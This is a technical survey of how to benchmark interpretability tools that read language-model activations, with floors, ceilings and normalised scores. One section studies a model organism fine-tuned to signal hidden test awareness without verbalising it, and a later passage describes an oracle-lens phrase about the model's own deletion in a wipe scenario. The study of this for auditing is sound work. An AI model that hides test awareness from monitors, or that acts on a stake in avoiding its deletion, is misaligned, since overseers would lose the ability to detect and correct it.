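| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random tags. Its tiny gain on real tags could therefore come entirely from a greater capacity to memorise, so it is weak evidence of nonlinear structure in ELMo. The linear probe also learned 71.2% of the random tags, because ELMo's activations identify words well and most test words also appear in the training text. Shrinking the nonlinear probe's hidden layer to ten units recovered much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to limit overfitting, did not reliably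 help.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored slightly higher on accuracy because it makes the word itself easier to identify.

Other papers object to how the control task is designed or interpreted. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a control but argues that this one removes the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it has only one tag in the control task, so the ideal predictor memorises each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that control accuracy measures the probe alone. Control accuracy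 fell substantially for all three probing methods it tested when a random language model replaced the trained one. Subtracting control accuracy from accuracy on the real task can therefore penalise an activation for encoding word identity clearly.

One alternative, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), scores a probe by how compactly it lets one encode the labels. This score also counts the effort of learning the labels and needs no tuning for selectivity. The paper on ambiguity proposed another measure, information gain. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity and information gain have very similar errors if both use log loss. When selectivity used accuracy instead, its rank correlation with information gain was only 0.09 to 0.16 across three languages. That is about as weak as the correlation between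 the accuracy and log-loss versions of selectivity, so the choice of loss may matter more here than the choice of measure.

A reader still needs a floor. An activation oracle has billions of parameters and about a million training examples, so the worry about a 1,000-unit probe applies much more strongly to it. The closest equivalent for readers is Li and colleagues' test with facts that only the reader's model had learned.

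### Detecting a test from activations

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* compares a probe, the J-lens and an activation oracle on one subject model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises that it is being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign labels each conversation. They built every method on the original Qwen, so that none had learned what the sign meant, and read activations from before the sign appeared.

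They tried ten probes. Four came from pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user", and six from reasoning in which the original model had mentioned a test. For the J-lens, they tried 22 readouts, which add up the scores of chosen words. The most successful readout contrasted words like "exam", "benchmark" and "graded" with words like "customer", "production" and "genuine". Another reused a two-word list from Anthropic's work, "fictional" and "simulation".

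The last comparison switches off the oracle's adapter, the small set of added weights that holds all its training in reading activations. That leaves an ordinary Qwen with the same question and activation in its prompt. The table gives the AUC for predicting the sign from the last token before the model starts to reason, which was the best position for all the methods. The test sets are real user chats (WildChat), reasoning problems (BBH), and two collections of prompts with hints of a test.

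| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, best of ten | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Probe from 16 prompt pairs | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| J-lens, long word lists | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| J-lens, Anthropic's two words | 0.676 | 0.542 | 0.519 | 0.446 | 0.531 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |
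| Same model, no adapter | 0.431 | 0.196 | 0.294 | 0.512 | 0.362 |

The oracle did not perform well enough here to justify the extra resources it needs. On real chats it was barely better than chance, while the best probe and the best J-lens readout both scored around 0.8. The oracle had the highest score on EvalAwareBench, but its 95% interval overlaps with the J-lens's. None of the methods worked on Triggers.

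Linear probes and token lenses don't perform well either. The J-lens score of 0.717 comes from the best of 22 readouts, and the researchers needed the labels to identify it. An auditor using Anthropic's word list would have scored 0.531. Fitting a lens requires no labelled examples, but somebody still has to decide which words count as a detection, and here that choice changed the score by almost 0.2.

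At this position, none of the ten probes reached their floor, the 95th percentile of scores from neutral directions. The researchers scored twelve of these directions, which have no connection to tests, and chose a layer for each in the same way as for the probes. The neutral directions averaged 0.523, but their 95th percentile was 0.692, so a probe score of 0.661 is within the range they can reach. The J-lens median is above 0.692, but the researchers chose its readouts and layers differently, so it would need its own floor.

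BBH shows why the text-only baseline still matters when the rival methods need little compute. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, which is better than every method in the table.

The no-adapter row is a stronger baseline than it looks, because an AUC far below 0.5 means that the readout ranks the conversations backwards. Reversing the no-adapter scores gives 0.804 on BBH and 0.706 on EvalAwareBench. On WildChat it raises the score from 0.431 to 0.569, compared with the oracle's 0.562. The median becomes 0.638, slightly above the oracle's 0.632. An auditor without labels wouldn't know to reverse the scores, but wouldn't know which of the oracle's 18 readouts to use either. The paper also reports the no-adapter model's own best readout, which scores 0.580 without any reversal, so training the oracle added little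 on either calculation.

The probes can't show that the subject model hadn't recognised the test by that point, because the researchers deliberately didn't train them on the sign. This makes the probes a fair comparison for the other methods, but poor evidence about what the activations contained. A probe trained on the sign would be no use to an auditor, but it would show whether the activations contained anything for the other methods to find.

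Another experiment in the paper shows that a direction can fail as a probe and still affect what the model does. The direction from the 16 prompt pairs predicted the sign no better than chance on three of the four test sets. But when the researchers added it to the subject model's activations on WildChat, the sign appeared in 37.5% of answers instead of 14.8%. When they subtracted it, the rate fell to 0.9%. Steering of this kind can affect many things at once, so these results don't prove that the direction represents awareness of a test.

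### Blind spots in fine-tuned oracles

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* gives the clearest case of a reader failing on information that was available. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle only on the original model, but an auditor who suspects a particular model might reasonably train an oracle on that model's own activations, hoping it will specialize in that model. The paper tests this with Qwen3-8B and five secret words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book".

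The specialist oracles did worse than the oracle trained on the original model. When the subject models had been trained only on Taboo conversations and gave hints willingly, the oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret word. Counting words closely associated with the secret word as correct raises these figures to 99%, 86% and 51%, so strict marking doesn't explain most of the gap. When the subject models refused to give hints, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

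The researchers applied the logit lens to a late layer of the oracles themselves to find out where the word was lost. The table gives the secret word's median rank, out of about 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary, when the subject model was giving hints.

| Secret word | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracles trained on other secret words | Oracle trained on this secret word |
|---|---|---|---|
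| "book" | 1 | 1–34 | 97 |
| "flag" | 1 | 1–13 | 247 |
| "leaf" | 3 | 15–367 | 8,788 |
| "moon" | 1 | 1–29 | 267 |
| "wave" | 2 | 7–48 | 252 |

Linear probes on the same layer could still identify which of the five words the subject model was hiding. Their accuracy was about 93% inside the oracles that failed to name their own word and 94% inside the oracle trained on the original model, compared with 20% by chance. The researchers conclude that the failing oracles encode the word but fail to output it.

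The probe results are weaker evidence for this than they look. The folds were not grouped by subject model, so activations from the same fine-tuned model appeared in both the training and test data. The probe could have learned to recognise the ten subject models and memorised a word for each. Hewitt and Liang's control could help test this if it assigned random labels to subject models instead of words, to see whether the probe learns those labels too. The researchers acknowledge the problem for their probes on the subject models' activations. Those probes were at least 98% accurate even when the prompt was an unrelated arithmetic question. On some of these unrelated prompts, a logit lens applied to the change from fine-tuning did hardly better than with shuffled labels.

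The probes inside the oracles have a second problem. The researchers averaged each oracle's activations over the answer it was writing, so if an oracle consistently wrote "tree" for the "leaf" model, a probe could identify "leaf" from that wrong answer.

Even without the probes, three other results show that the blind spot is in the oracle. The oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time from the same subject models' activations, so the activations contained the information. The researchers also removed the failing oracles' fine-tuning from a few layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the probability of the secret word, while removing it from the early layers had no effect or made the problem worse. Finally, when one subject model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and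 "moon" a much higher one, while the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

A plausible explanation is that the "leaf" oracle learned to suppress the trace of "leaf" in its activations, because the trace was present throughout training and almost never relevant to the answer. All the oracles trained on the same questions and answers, and only the activations differed, so using the trace would have caused mistakes. The failing oracles often remained confident in the wrong word, so an auditor couldn't rely on low confidence as a warning. A lens or a second oracle, trained on the original model, would give the auditor a chance of noticing the error.

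### Why a probe is not a strict ceiling

A linear probe can show that a reader missed something, but its score isn't an upper limit on what a reader could get, for a few reasons. The simplest is that a reader can combine features in ways that a linear probe can't. Suppose a subject model represents whether the user claims to be British or American and, separately, whether the user's spelling is British or American. The auditor asks whether the two match. If the four combinations are equally common and each feature has its own direction, a linear probe can get at most three of the four right, or 75%, while a nonlinear reader can get all four.

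Real gains from nonlinear probes are harder to interpret. On the task of linking each word to its grammatical parent, Hewitt and Liang got 89.0% accuracy with a simple bilinear probe and 92.3% with a probe that had a hidden layer. The second probe also scored 93.0% on the random control, so its selectivity (task accuracy minus control accuracy) was −0.7 points. These figures don't show whether it read more from the activations than the simpler probe did.

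Even a linear method can beat a trained probe. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested whether the correct answer could be read from the activations of the language model Minerva-7B in 29 cases where the model had answered wrongly. The J-lens found the correct answer in 25 cases. A linear probe restricted to the same band of layers found it in 14, and one at its own best layer found it in 18. The J-lens's advantage over the best-layer probe is uncertain, since the J-lens alone succeeded on 11 items and the probe alone on 4 (p = 0.118). For choosing between fixed answers at a given layer, the best possible linear probe would do at least as well as the J-lens, because it could have learned the same rows. But a real probe has to learn good rows from a limited set of labelled facts and then apply them to different facts.

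The labels also distort the comparison in the other direction, by making the probe's task easier. A twenty-way probe for Taboo is given the list of words and trained on examples of each, while the oracle has to produce the word from its whole vocabulary. If the probe scored 95% and the oracle 21%, this would prove that the activations distinguish the twenty models, but not that an oracle without the list could have reached 95%. The oracle has an advantage when it reads fifty activations and the probe reads one.

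A probe that clearly beats its control gives a lower bound on how much of the property one can recover from the activations when labels are available. A tool that combines features differently or reads more activations could recover more.

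## Upper bounds from known answers

A probe gives a lower bound, but an experimenter can also estimate an upper bound by giving a method part of the answer, so that one of its steps can't fail, and measuring how well the remaining steps do. Which part the experimenter supplies determines what the result bounds.

### The Concept Lens benchmark

Gong and colleagues tested Concept Lens on 2,400 fill-in sentences, or clozes, each with an unstated concept linking the description to the answer. In the paper's opening example, the description is "the boundary around an object that has gravity strong enough to trap light" and the answer is "event horizon". A model would presumably first work out that the object is a black hole, so "black hole" is the target for the tool reading its activations. The researchers chose the concepts and relations, and GPT-5.5 wrote the clozes in 1,200 pairs, with instructions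 to describe each concept well enough to identify it without naming it or giving the answer. Every target is two to four tokens long, so a token lens can't return it whole.

Concept Lens starts by proposing candidates. It takes first tokens from a token lens and has the subject model complete them, with the cloze as context. At each layer, it uses the lens's top 100 entries and keeps at most 25 candidates.

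The second step ranks the candidates against every token in the vocabulary. It puts each candidate into a fixed prompt that tells the subject model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. Traces of the concept remain in the activations while the model processes the sentence about Paris. The method subtracts the usual background from those activations and averages them to get a vector for the concept. It then measures how closely this vector's direction matches that of the activation from the cloze. A cloze counts as a success if the target ranks in the top ten at any layer in a band chosen beforehand.

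In the oracle-candidate setting, the experimenters add the target to the list at every layer in the band. The table gives the results for the J-lens version on all five subject models.

| Subject model | Target proposed | Top ten, end to end | Top ten, target supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2% | 44.3% | 91.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4% | 37.4% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6% | 31.5% | 98.8% |
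| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.1% | 23.1% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.4% | 46.5% | 83.3% |

### Where the method fails

The share of targets proposed is already a ceiling, because the ranking step can't recover a concept that isn't on the list. Researchers on entity linking, the task of matching names in a text to entries in a database, use the same measure. *Improving Candidate Generation for Low-resource Cross-lingual Entity Linking* (2020) calls it gold candidate recall. If $c_i$ is the target for item $i$ and $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the list of candidates, then

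$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i\in\mathcal{C}_i]$$

and the end-to-end score is the coverage multiplied by the success rate among the covered items. On Qwen3.6-27B, this is 30.1% × 76.7% = 23.1%.

The method therefore failed on 76.9% of the clozes. In 69.9% it never proposed the target, and in 7.0% it proposed the target but left it out of the top ten, so about nine in ten failures happened when proposing candidates. Losses can be split much more evenly between the two steps in other systems. The entity linker in *PNEL* (2020) lost 24.7 points of recall when generating candidates and another 23.7 when ranking them.

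This count doesn't prove that better proposals would help, because the ranking step might have rejected the missing concepts anyway. The oracle-candidate setting tests this by supplying the target, and 80.2% of all clozes then succeeded. The method had already proposed the target in 30.1% of clozes, which account for between 23.1 and 30.1 of those percentage points. The rest came from the other 69.9% of clozes, so the ranking step put between 72% and 82% of the missing concepts in the top ten. It did about as well on these as on the concepts that the first step had found, so the main problem was that the first step often failed to propose the target.

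Gong and colleagues gave the subject models only the cloze and the target's first token, and the models completed the concept exactly in 89.9% of cases. Failed completions therefore account for little of the loss. Most of it probably comes from missing the right first token or dropping the right candidate during the search.

An experiment with the R-lens gives more direct evidence because it changed the first step and kept the second. The subject model proposed concepts from the cloze without a first token from a lens. On Qwen3.6-27B, this raised coverage from 43.0% to 61.7% and the end-to-end score from 40.3% to 52.8%. Both figures fell on the other four models, so the lens tokens usually helped.

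The 80.2% is a generous upper bound on what better proposals could achieve. Adding the target at each of the 52 layers in Qwen3.6-27B's band gives the ranking step 52 chances to select it, while a real proposer might find the target at only a few layers. The target is also ranked against at most 25 other proposed concepts per layer, and the ranking would be harder if a proposer found more targets by listing hundreds of concepts.

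### Dictionaries built from labels

Experimenters can also use known answers to build the directions that a method is meant to find. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* to get a reference point for sparse autoencoders, which learn their directions without labels. They used GPT-2 Small and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They labelled each sentence with the repeated name, the other name and which of the two comes first.

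For each value $v$ of a label, such as "Mary" for the other name, the dictionary entry is the average activation over the $n_v$ sentences with that value, minus the overall average $\bar h$:

$$u_v=\frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{k:\,a(x_k)=v}h(x_k)-\bar h$$

Here $a(x_k)$ is the label's value for sentence $x_k$. Adding the three relevant entries to $\bar h$ approximates the activation. To change one name to another, the experimenter subtracts the old name's entry and adds the new one's. The experimenter then compares this edit with a full replacement, which swaps in the activation from a sentence that has the new name. Makelov and colleagues report that edits with the labelled dictionary led to the same next token as a full replacement more than 80% of the time, though for the repeated name, making no edit often gave the same token too.

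Sparse autoencoders trained on the same kind of sentence did worse. They could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that appears once, but only by altering more entries than the labelled dictionary needed. Without that dictionary for comparison, one couldn't tell whether the autoencoders were weak or whether no small set of directions could make these changes.

The labelled dictionary shows what directions of this kind can achieve, but it isn't a strict maximum, because another dictionary could agree with the full replacement more often than one made from simple averages. The labels also have to match how the model processes the sentence. Makelov and colleagues call the choice of labels crucial and tried several sets. Their method partly protects against a bad choice, because with enough data the entries for a label shrink to zero if the activations contain no linear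 trace of it.

Template Lens is a similar case among activation readers. Gong and colleagues built each of its concept directions from activations on 200 sentence beginnings that lead naturally to that concept. With the target supplied, it ranked 67.5% to 80.8% of targets in the top ten, depending on the model. The J-lens version of Concept Lens did better on all five models without this preparation. Part of the gap may arise because Template Lens ranked each target against 38,400 stored concepts. Still, building directions from known answers doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

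### Limits from the grader and the subject model

Even a perfect reader can score below 100% if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the grader rejects a share $\alpha$ of correct answers and accepts a share $\beta$ of wrong ones. A reader that is right with probability $p$ then gets an average score of

$$s=p(1-\alpha)+(1-p)\beta$$

A reader that is always right scores $1-\alpha$, which is the ceiling, and a reader that is always wrong still scores $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 10% and $\beta$ is 5%, a reader that is right 60% of the time scores 56%, and no reader can score more than 90%.

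Both error rates can depend on the format of the answers. A strict string match counts a good synonym as a failure, and it penalizes descriptive phrases more than the short labels that Concept Lens returns. When Gong and colleagues accepted any output that mentioned the target, instead of requiring an exact match, the oracle lens's score rose from 0.38% to 2.17% and Concept Lens's stayed the same.

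When a language model answers questions from a reader's output, its mistakes also lower the ceiling on the reader's score. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a wrong answer can come from a bad reconstruction or from Qwen3-32B misreading a good one. Giving Qwen the original text would measure Qwen's own errors and provide a ceiling for the reconstructions. The best reconstructions of Llama's activations scored 0.624, which would be 89% of a ceiling of 0.70 but only 66% of a ceiling of 0.95. The paper also directly compares the names and numbers in the original and reconstructed texts, which avoids Qwen's errors but covers only part of the content.

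The subject model's accuracy also limits how well a faithful reader can score against the true answers. Such a reader reports what the model represents, including its mistakes, so if the model has the wrong belief on 20% of the questions, the reader scores at most 80%. A reader that scores 90% must be getting some answers elsewhere, perhaps from its own training. An auditor who wants to know what the model believes should grade the reader against the model's beliefs, as far as other evidence shows them.

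The subject model's accuracy when it answers in words is only a rough estimate of this limit. A model can represent the right answer and still give a wrong one, as Minerva-7B seems to have done. It can also have learned a fact that isn't represented in the particular activation the reader gets, which could explain part of the gap between the activation oracles and their subject models on the invented people.

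### Putting the score on a scale

A normalised score extends the usual adjustment for chance to any floor and ceiling:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The rescaled score is 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling. For the grader described above, it is (56 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 0.60, which is the reader's true accuracy. This works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rate for every method.

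For Concept Lens with the J-lens, the random ordering can serve as the floor and the oracle-candidate score as the ceiling. The random-ordering score is 0.03% for Llama-3.1-8B and rounds to 0.0% for Qwen3.6-27B.

$$\text{Llama-3.1-8B: }\frac{44.3-0.03}{91.9-0.03}=0.48\qquad \text{Qwen3.6-27B: }\frac{23.1-0.0}{80.2-0.0}=0.29$$

The method achieves about half of what its ranking step would allow on Llama and less than a third on Qwen.

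A lower ceiling can raise a method's normalised score even if the method reads activations no better. With the R-lens, Concept Lens scored 61.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and 61.8% on Llama-3.3-70B, but the normalised scores are 0.65 and 0.76. The ranking step did worse on the larger model, so the ceiling there was 81.8% instead of 95.9%, which raised the normalised score.

A normalised score depends on the floor as well as the ceiling. Gong and colleagues also had each subject model propose concepts from the cloze, then ranked them by how likely they were as continuations under the model. This method uses the text and reads no activations, so it can serve as a text-only floor. Multiplying its coverage by its success rate on the covered targets gives about 30% for Llama-3.1-8B and 52% for Qwen3.6-27B. With these floors, Llama's normalised score falls from 0.48 to 0.23 and Qwen's from 0.29 to −1.03.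 The negative score means that the J-lens version of Concept Lens did far worse on Qwen than the text-only method.

### Narrow gaps and competing ceilings

If the floor and ceiling are close together, small errors change the normalised score a lot. An error of one point in the raw score changes the normalised score by $1/(\text{ceiling}-\text{floor})$, where the floor and ceiling are in percentage points. For Qwen3.6-27B and the random floor, the gap is about 80 points, so the change is about 0.01. Suppose a different test has a floor of 78%, a ceiling of 82% and a score of 80%. The normalised score is 0.50, but if each of the three figures could be off by one point, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

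Makelov and colleagues plotted the success of their edits on a scale where 0 means no edit and 1 means an edit with the labelled dictionary. For the repeated name, these two reference points often differed by less than the margin of error, so most of those results could not show whether the autoencoders had succeeded. An auditor should report the raw score, floor and ceiling next to any normalised score, with an uncertainty range that accounts for error in all three.

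The choice of ceiling can also change which method ranks first. The next table compares three methods on Llama-3.3-70B and gives two normalised scores for each, both using the random floor of 0.08%. One score uses the method's coverage as the ceiling, and the other uses the method's score when the target is supplied.

| Method | End to end | Coverage | Target supplied | Normalised by coverage | Normalised by supplied score |
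|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens, R-lens | 61.8% | 75.5% | 81.8% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Concept Lens, J-lens | 46.5% | 56.4% | 83.3% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Template Lens | 23.5% | 25.7% | 80.8% | 0.91 | 0.29 |

Template Lens comes first when coverage is the ceiling and last when the supplied score is. Its fixed list contains only a quarter of the targets, but it ranks nearly all of those in the top ten. Using coverage as the ceiling does not penalize it for missing concepts, which makes sense for measuring how well it ranks the concepts on its list. For an auditor trying to find an unknown concept, the supplied score is a better ceiling, though comparing the raw results would also work. Enlarging the list would help, since tripling it from 12,800 concepts raised coverage from 10.8% to 25.7%.

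### When the model may not represent the concept

All of these calculations assume that the activations contain the information the reader is meant to find. Gong and colleagues concede that the subject models may not represent the intermediate concepts in their benchmark at all. A model that has often seen event horizons described in terms of gravity and trapped light could go straight from the description to the answer. A faithful reader would then not report "black hole", and the benchmark would count the omission as an error.

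Even when the target is supplied, "black hole" could reach the top ten because its vector resembles an activation about gravity and light, without the model ever having identified the object. The 80.2% for Qwen3.6-27B therefore isn't an estimate of how often the model represents the intended concept.

Replacing concepts in the activations gives somewhat better evidence. Under the researchers' stricter measure, a trial succeeds only if the new concept's answer enters the model's top ten and the original answer drops out. With the J-lens, 59.0% of trials succeeded on Llama-3.3-70B but only 15.7% on Qwen3.6-27B. A success suggests that the model uses the concept to reach its answer, but a failure could mean that the model didn't represent the concept or that the edit was too crude.

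Results also depend on the prompt's wording. The researchers turned 1,518 of the clozes into questions and instructions that asked for the same answers. On Qwen3-14B, Concept Lens put between 0.3% and 4.2% of the targets in the top ten across these wordings, compared with 31.5% on the full benchmark. On Llama-3.1-8B, the range was 30.6% to 43.1%. The paper suggests that Qwen may not consistently form the intermediate concept with these prompts. If so, the 98.8% ceiling from the original clozes can't be used to estimate what a reader could achieve on the reworded ones.

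One remedy is to train the subject model so that its activations hold known content. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) did this, then trained readers by the same procedure on the resulting model and on a control. The words in the readers' descriptions were true 44% of the time for the trained model and 6% for the control. A low score can therefore be due to the subject model rather than the reader's training procedure. However, results from such a model may not carry over to ordinary models, which aren't trained to make their activations easy to read.

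### Readers that work differently

The 80.2% ceiling on Qwen3.6-27B applies only to ranking with the J-lens, and the R-lens reaches 90.6% in the same setting. Activation oracles and NLAs don't rank a list of candidates, so the ceiling is even less likely to apply to them.

A reader that works by text inversion could beat both figures without finding the intermediate concept in the activation. GPT-5.5 wrote the descriptions to identify the concepts, so a capable language model that recovered a description could probably name the target. Even if an activation oracle scored 95% on this benchmark, above the ceiling for Concept Lens, the auditor would still need a text-only baseline to judge whether the oracle had read anything beyond the description.

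## The oracle lens and whether it marks an upper bound

The ceilings for Concept Lens apply only to its own way of ranking candidates. A ceiling for readers in general would have to come from a tool with very few restrictions. The published results don't support using the oracle lens for this. If it lists nothing about a concept, an auditor can't conclude from those results that the activation contains nothing about that concept that any reader could put into words. The oracle lens still looks like a natural choice, because it can output any phrase and its training rewards it for accounting for as much of the activation as possible.

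### Template vectors

The oracle lens builds on the template lens, and both come from an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Extending the J-lens from single tokens to phrases is hard because the probability of a phrase's later tokens depends on the model having already written the earlier ones.

The template lens avoids this problem by using averages. For each of roughly 12,700 common words, the researchers had Claude write short passages that lead naturally to the word and stop just before it. The passages vary in topic and style and never contain the word. The researchers then ran the subject model on the passages and averaged its activations at the last position, which gives a vector $\mu_w$ for word $w$ at each layer. The template for a layer is

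$$t_w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu)$$

The researchers compute the mean activation $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ from all the passages together. Subtracting the mean removes what the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse covariance, a step called whitening, gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. To read an activation, the auditor projects it onto every template and lists the words with the highest scores.

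The paper uses a result called Stein's lemma to explain why this might resemble the J-lens. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the model continues with $w$ when its activation is $x$, and let $P(w)$ be the overall frequency of $w$. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)]=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)]=P(w)\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu)$$

The left side is the average effect that a small change in the activation has on the probability of $w$, which is close to what the J-lens measures. The right side is the template with $\lambda=0$, multiplied by a constant. Real activations aren't Gaussian, and the next word depends on more than one activation, so the paper treats the lemma only as motivation.

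The researchers compared the two lenses on 126 prompts, each with an unstated intermediate concept one to four tokens long. The J-lens did much worse on longer concepts, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Templates also work for editing activations. When they asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and replaced the "Tchaikovsky" template with the "Beethoven" one, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German".

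However, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer in early layers, where the J-lens would show an intermediate step. Even at the last layer, when the list contained the model's next word, that word was among the top ten templates only 67% of the time. A few words also ranked high on many unrelated transcripts, so the researchers removed them from the list. Adding a word to the list takes a few hundred runs of the subject model. An open version for Qwen3.6-27B, described in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, has 13,174 entries, including phrases such as "ice cream", but its list is also fixed in advance.

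### Learning to propose phrases

The oracle lens replaces the fixed list with two trained models. The reconstructor takes a phrase and returns a direction. It learns from template vectors but can also produce directions for phrases that have no template. The oracle takes an activation and returns a short list of phrases. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle when the directions for those phrases add up to a vector close to the activation.

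To score a list of $K$ phrases, the reconstructor turns them into directions $d_1,\dots,d_K$. A least-squares fit then finds the best weight for each direction, with no negative weights allowed. If $x$ is the centred and whitened activation, the weights and the share of variance explained are

$$\hat c=\arg\min_{c_k\ge 0}\Big\lVert x-\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k d_k\Big\rVert^2,\qquad \text{share}=1-\frac{\lVert x-\sum_k \hat c_k d_k\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

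For example, suppose $x=(2,-1,2)$ and two phrases have the directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8,0)$. If negative weights were allowed, weights of 2.75 and −1.25 would match the first two coordinates exactly and explain 5/9 of the variance, or 56%. With non-negative weights, the best choice is 2 and 0, which explains 4/9, or 44%, so the second phrase adds nothing to the score. Without the non-negativity rule, the oracle could earn a reward for listing a phrase whose direction is nearly opposite to the activation.

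The researchers keep the reconstructor frozen during reinforcement learning. This is the main difference from the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who train the describing model and the rebuilding model together. Two models trained together can develop a private code. For instance, the describing model might write "a letter from a lawyer" for any formal text, and the rebuilding model might learn to map that phrase to the activation for formal text. The reconstruction would be good even though the text had nothing to do with lawyers. A frozen reconstructor can't adapt, so the phrase is rewarded only if its existing direction helps rebuild the activation. The reconstruction must also be a weighted sum of these directions, which leaves less room for a code.

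The paper reports only a suspicion that the oracle lens confabulates less than NLAs. A false phrase can still earn a reward if its direction overlaps with that of a true one. Reinforcement learning could also lead the oracle to produce odd phrases that the frozen reconstructor happens to turn into useful directions.

### The case for treating it as a ceiling

The examples in the paper make the oracle lens look much more informative than a token lens, because its phrases convey things that no single token could. In one conversation, a user had described taking an overdose of acetaminophen (paracetamol). When the user began a follow-up question, before the assistant had replied, the phrases described the dose as toxic. On buggy Python code, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating" and the beginning of the resulting error message.

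Some of the oracle lens's phrases comment on the situation instead of predicting the text. In a test scenario, an email announced that an AI system would be wiped. At the email's timestamp, the oracle lens produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the subject model continued from the same point, it wrote only ordinary timestamp text, such as "2 hours ago".

The oracle's training also supports the case that it marks an upper bound. The reward depends on the whole activation, so training favors descriptions that include anything that accounts for much of it. The oracle also requires far more training than a token lens. The dataset for one open version, *oracle-lens-data*, contains about 1.49 million conversations generated with Qwen3.6-27B. One might therefore expect a tool that needs less training to find nothing in the same activation that the oracle missed.

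The examples are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers selected them. The researchers showed nine prompts, and for two of those they printed whichever of five outputs best rebuilt the activation. Many of the phrases could also come from text inversion. For example, a language model that recovered the gist of the email from the activation could have added the line about deletion on its own.

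### What the reconstruction scores bound

On Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens's phrases explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance. The NLAs' scores of 0.6 to 0.8 are not directly comparable, because they come from a different measure and other models, but according to the paper, NLAs reconstruct activations considerably better than the oracle lens does.

The 69% of the variance that the oracle lens leaves unexplained may not matter. The paper suggests that the lens might extract only the representations that the model could express in words, while NLAs are meant to reconstruct everything, including details of grammar and formatting. If so, 31% could be close to all that a tool that reads activations should report. But nobody has measured how much of the variance belongs to representations that the model could express in words, so the oracle lens could also be missing most of them.

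For the open version, the procedure that produced its training data, called the teacher, is a more useful reference point. According to Gong and colleagues, the developers first built a dictionary of phrase directions. They then used the teacher to break each activation down into entries from this dictionary, and trained the oracle on the resulting lists. The model card, *Oracle Lens*, reports how much whitened variance the teacher and the trained oracles explain with eight phrases on held-out activations. The oracles differ in how they receive the activation and in how many of the teacher's lists they were trained on.

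| Version | Teacher's lists used in training | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | – | 0.483 |
| Activation added at layer 44 | 10,000 | 0.157 |
| Activation added at layer 44 | 30,000 | 0.154 |
| Activation added at layer 44 | 100,000 | 0.183 |
| Activation added at layer 44 | 200,000 | 0.179 |
| Activation substituted at layer 1 | 30,000 | 0.172 |
| Activation substituted at layer 1 | 100,000 | 0.188 |
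| One oracle for eleven layers | 20,000 per layer | 0.178 (mean) |

The version recommended in the card scores 0.183, which is 38% of the teacher's score. An auditor who took 0.183 as the most that eight phrases could explain would underestimate that limit by a factor of 2.6, since the teacher's lists already score higher. More data of the same kind doesn't seem to help, because doubling the number of lists from 100,000 to 200,000 didn't raise the score.

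The real ceiling for this method is the best score that any $K$ phrases could reach. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of available directions, then

$$\text{ceiling}_K=\max_{d_1,\dots,d_K\in\mathcal{D}}\ \text{share}(d_1,\dots,d_K)$$

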